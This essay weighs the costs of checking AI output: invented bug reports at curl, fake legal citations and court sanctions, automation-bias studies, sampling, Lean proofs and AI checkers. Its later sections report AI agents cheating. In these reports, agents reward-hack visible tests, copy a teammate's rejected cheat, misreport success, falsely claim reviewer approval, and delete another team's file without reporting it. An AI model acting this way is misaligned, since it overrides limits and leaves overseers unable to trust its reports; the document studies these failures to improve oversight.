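Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem, because paper mills and careless authors can keep using less reliable systems. Ma may be too pessimistic about quality, since invented reports at curl almost vanished within a few months. But curl's maintainers then had more to check than before, which supports Ma's concern about volume.

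### When recipients gain

AI can save recipients time too. If it makes the analyst's report clearer, so that each of her five colleagues reads it 10 minutes faster, the organization saves 90 minutes instead of 40.

Recipients may also gain from work that would not otherwise exist. curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to November, and fixing them made its users safer from attackers with the same AI tools. But a few maintainers do the work while billions of people benefit. Making it harder to report flaws would be a poor way to address this imbalance. Stenberg would rather see companies that depend on curl pay for more developers.

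In court, someone who can't afford a lawyer might use AI to bring a valid claim that she would otherwise have dropped. The hours that the judge and the defendant then spend on it are not wasted. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that AI had improved access to justice, even though many of the invented citations come from people without lawyers.

### Making the sender pay

A good remedy would give senders a reason to check without discouraging valuable work. A refundable fee could do this in principle. Suppose a project pays $500 for each confirmed flaw, and a careless reporter is right 1% of the time. Each report earns her $5 on average and costs almost nothing to send, so she sends as many as she can. If she also has to pay a $20 deposit, which she loses when she is wrong, her average result is

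0.01 × $500 − 0.99 × $20 = −$14.80

A careful researcher who is right half the time would still expect to earn $240. But someone has to decide who gets the deposit back, which would be contentious for reports like the 36 that described real bugs as vulnerabilities. In court, even a small fee could keep out people with valid claims and no money. curl instead reduced the incentive by ending its payments. AI tools were improving at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much ending payments contributed to the disappearance of invented reports.

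Limits on how much each person may send would protect recipients more directly, but they block good work along with bad. They also fail where people can easily change identity, as curl's bans did, so they should work better inside a company.

Evidence that the sender has checked an output is useful if the recipient can confirm it quickly. A statement that the sender has checked is easy to fake, as Stenberg found. A reproducer, a short program that triggers the suspected fault, is better evidence. AI tools now often supply good reproducers, so maintainers can confirm a fault faster, but they still have to judge whether it matters.

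For legal citations, the sender can do the equivalent check with free tools that compare them with real court records (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). This can save both the judge and the opposing lawyer from having to do the check themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

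Courts can also fine careless senders. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for failing to verify a brief she had drafted with AI and for not being forthcoming about it. That money goes to the court, so it doesn't compensate an opponent who spent hours looking for invented cases.

Awards of legal costs compensate the people who did the checking. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations, Bloomberg Government reports. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a similar order in New York. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes another case, in which a judge barred a lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

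Most penalties are probably too small on their own to deter people. Suppose a lawyer saves $600 worth of time by not checking a brief, and one unchecked brief in a hundred leads to a penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $60,000 to make checking worthwhile on financial grounds alone. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, examined the American entries in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers and found a median of $3,000 among those that listed a dollar amount.

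Many cases end without a financial penalty. Langham (2026) counted 97 monetary sanctions among 524 American cases in 2025, and 58 among 668 in 2026 up to late July. Lawyers also risk their reputations and licenses. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a lawyer in November 2026 over four invented cases and other violations. But most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no license to lose and often have little money.

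An employer has simpler options than fines. *AI Debt* proposes review gates, clear rules about when work counts as finished, and rights for recipients. One such right might let any of the analyst's five readers return a report with inconsistent figures instead of repairing it. If she expects them to use this right, she has a reason to do the 20-minute check before sending the report.

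## How well do people check, and can checking be made cheaper?

The right to return a faulty report helps readers only if they notice the faults. Many of the earlier examples assumed that a check catches 80% of errors. In experiments, people have often caught a much smaller share when the wrong output looked plausible.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

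| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI was wrong. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the system was simulated, so the figures don't apply directly to a real one. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep using a system that was wrong in 30% of cases for long. The study compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists would have done better without AI. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with real AI support found more cancers than those without it.

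Experience protected readers better in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers rated 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. With so few readers, the difference could be due to the individuals as much as to their experience.

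Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Suppose the analyst notices something odd in 80% of faulty drafts and 10% of sound ones. If one draft in ten is faulty, the chance that an odd-looking draft is faulty is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%

If only one draft in a hundred is faulty, the chance that an odd-looking draft is faulty falls to about 7%. She will usually find nothing wrong when she follows one up, so she may well stop checking them, and then she will miss the faulty drafts.

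The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Under an amendment, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). None of these experiments tested whether being aware of the bias reduces it.

### Better tools and less effort

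A better tool can let more errors through if its user stops checking, as in the earlier example of the analyst's drafts. Dell'Acqua reaches the same conclusion in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, using a mathematical model of a recruiter who can either study an application or save effort by following an AI's recommendation.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. The applications came from an international survey that included a maths test, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters had help from an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and they knew which they had. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on the applications, were less likely to follow the AI automatically, and judged the applicants more accurately.

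The evidence about effort is more convincing than the evidence about accuracy. Collins (*Human-AI collaboration*, 2024) calculates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The two AI groups differ more clearly on a score that also counts recruiters' confidence, but even that difference is barely significant. The instructions also described the better AI more favorably, so the wording could have caused the difference. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

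Recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation. They put in less effort than the other group, but overruled the AI often enough to lower their score by about 11 percentage points. People can evidently reject an AI's recommendations too often even when they check them too little.

### Making people answer first

An employer could counter automation bias by making people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people in the United States. Participants saw a picture of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with a similar flavor but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the others,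 they had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Answer first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three delaying designs did not differ significantly, so the results don't show that answering first works better than the other two. On a stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

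The delays did not make people more accurate overall, apparently because they also led people to reject more good suggestions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that on the other meals people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% with a delay.

Participants found the delaying designs more complex and liked them slightly less (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), though the difference in liking was not significant. Across all the designs, people who liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so an employer who picks the most popular design may get one that makes errors harder to catch.

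Answering first can also defeat the tool's purpose, because an analyst who makes her own forecast before seeing the model's has already done the work the model was supposed to save her. She may then cling to her forecast, as the evaluators in Ghana seem to have done when they disregarded GPT-4's scores.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's output does not guarantee a proper check afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. But when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment, so they may not have seen anything new in the scan.

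### Work that only looks finished

An output can also pass a check because the system took a shortcut that the check doesn't cover. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The shares ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

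In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Someone who checked only whether free space had increased would have approved the work.

Agents may cheat less often in everyday work than in Gray Swan's tests, which used scenarios chosen to detect cheating. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. At that rate, a team that runs 100 sessions a day could expect about two severe cases daily. These could do damage, and the team might miss them because they are rare.

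Asking an AI agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

### Links to the source

A tool can make checking faster by linking each claim to the exact passage that supports it. Suppose a report contains 40 figures, and an analyst needs three minutes to find each one in the company's records. Checking them all takes two hours. If each link opens the right page at the right line, she only has to compare the two numbers. At half a minute per figure, the whole check takes 20 minutes. The links are useful because she can see for herself whether each passage supports the figure.

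The reader has to open the link, however. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write false news articles. The articles typically combined real institutions, such as the Federal Reserve, with invented experts. A reader who takes a familiar name as evidence could find such an article more convincing than one with no sources.

Even a genuine passage may be out of date or differ subtly in meaning from the claim. As with the citations in a legal brief, checking every link won't reveal what the report leaves out, such as a large customer's cancelled order.

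Ma proposes extending the idea from single facts to whole arguments. Scientists would publish each paper with a "blueprint", a map of its claims, evidence and assumptions that shows which of them support or contradict one another. A reviewer could then examine one part of the argument without first reconstructing the rest from the prose. Making a good map takes expert judgment, but the author does it once and every reader benefits. A map that takes an hour to make and saves each of 20 readers ten minutes would save 2 hours and 20 minutes overall.

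### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Software can take over some checks entirely. A programmer can write tests that run code on examples with known answers, and repeat them in seconds whenever the code changes. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. If the only test of a sales program checks that it adds 40 and 60 to get 100, a program that always returns 100 will pass.

AI agents do exploit gaps in the tests used to check their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Hiding some tests makes cheating harder, provided the agents can't find them. NIST, the American standards agency, describes agents that solved test problems by using information they were not meant to have. Somebody therefore has to check the tests and how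 the agent passed them, as well as the result.

In mathematics, a program can check an entire proof. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can process. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, nobody needs to read it to know that the formal statement follows from the axioms. This is true however long the proof is, and whether a person or an AI wrote it.

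People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Lean's natural numbers, for example, include no negative numbers, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. You can therefore prove in Lean that more than one natural number gives 0 when you subtract 5, which is false for ordinary subtraction. The proof would be correct, but a reader who assumed ordinary subtraction would draw the wrong conclusion.

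On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof followed a day later. OpenAI published both on 26 October and discusses the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Because of the Lean version, mathematicians don't have to check every step of the argument. They still have to compare the formal statement and the definitions behind it with the conjecture as people in the field understand it. If someone had accidentally formalized only a special case, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of a weaker result.

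Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than checking a long proof. But most office work has no formal statement to prove. Lean could confirm the arithmetic in a sales forecast, but not that customers will buy 140 units.

### Checking a sample

A company can also save time by checking only some outputs. Suppose it produces 1,000 AI-written drafts a month, 50 of them faulty, and each check takes 20 minutes. Suppose too that 200 of the drafts concern new customers or unusual orders, and that 40 of the 50 faulty drafts are among these. If checks find every error, the company can expect these results:

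| Drafts checked | Time | Faulty drafts found |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 333 hours | 50 |
| 200 chosen at random | 67 hours | 10 |
| The 200 risky ones | 67 hours | 40 |
| The 200 risky ones and 100 of the others, chosen at random | 100 hours | 41 |

Checking the risky drafts finds four times as many errors as checking 200 at random. The extra 100 checks in the last row find only about one more error, but they show whether the supposedly safe drafts are still safe. Without them, the company might not notice that a model update had introduced a new kind of error.

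A random sample is better for measuring the error rate than for catching errors. If the company checks 100 drafts at random and finds five faulty ones, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. That range may be enough to decide whether checking every draft is worthwhile, but dozens of faulty drafts could remain among the other 900. To confirm that errors are rare, the company needs a much larger sample, such as the 352 drafts in the earlier example.

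These figures assume that people notice the errors in front of them. A record of approvals can't confirm this, especially when many approvals carry no comment, as in the code reviews at He and colleagues' company. The company could find out by planting errors. If its staff catch 14 of 20 planted faulty drafts, they are catching roughly 70%, so if they also find 35 real errors, there were probably about 50 in total.

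Planting errors also makes faulty drafts more common, so staff have more reason to follow up when something looks odd. But if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones, the company will overestimate how well its staff catch real errors. It also has to remove every planted error before the drafts go out.

### AI that checks AI

An AI checker can examine far more outputs than a person can, but checking an output may cost much more than writing it. In *VEX-Bench*, an AI agent with web search fact-checked the false articles at an average cost of 17.9 cents each, about 12 times the 1.45 cents it cost to write one. The ratio ranged from 3.6 to 169 depending on which model had written the article.

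Most of that range comes from the cost of writing, which varied more than thirtyfold, and the ratio of 169 mostly reflects how cheaply Grok 4.1 Fast could write. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article. That is also cheap compared with human labor, since 18 cents pays for only about 21 seconds of work at $30 an hour. The bigger problem is that the agent could not settle claims that required private data or an expert's opinion.

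Checking only selected steps can reduce the cost further. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a small model to watch a coding agent at work. It scores each action that the agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent suggests alternatives and the small model picks the best. On 500 programming tasks, they compared this with other ways of checking an agent based on the model MiniMax-M2.7:

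| Method | Tasks solved | Cost, relative to no checking |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| The agent's own model compares alternatives at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| The small model intervenes in 3.4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| The agent's own model picks the best of three finished attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 |

The small model gave a better result than checking every step, at about a third of the cost. The gain over no checking was modest, about nine more tasks out of 500, and results varied by about a percentage point between runs. A second agent improved by a similar amount. Zou and his co-authors left out the cost of running the small model, which has to score every action, so the true cost is somewhat higher.

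The last row shows how much the result depends on the checker. At least one of the three attempts succeeded on 82.2% of tasks, so a perfect checker would have reached that figure. The agent's own model, used as the checker, did hardly better than a single attempt. It often produced a correct solution but could not reliably identify it.

A checker may fail in this way because it shares the author's errors, the risk that Catalini and his co-authors warned about. Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty and an AI checker catches 80% of errors, whatever their kind. Only 2% of the drafts will then have an undetected error. But if half the errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it will miss all of those, and the figure will be

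5% + 0.2 × 5% = 6%

A second copy of the same checker would reduce this only to about 5.2%, even if it caught 80% of the remaining errors of the other kind. A different kind of evidence would help more. For example, if the draft and the checker both assume that "sales" includes returned goods, comparing the total with the company's bank records may expose the mistake.

Finding an error may not be enough when several agents work together. In Vaid's experiments, agents could see their teammates' submissions, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. A company may therefore need to remove rejected work from the shared record as well as mark it as wrong.

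People can also check a random sample of the drafts that the AI checker has passed. If 5 out of 100 are faulty, then probably about 5% of all the passed drafts are. If all five count returned goods as sales, the company can write a test for that mistake and run it on every future draft.
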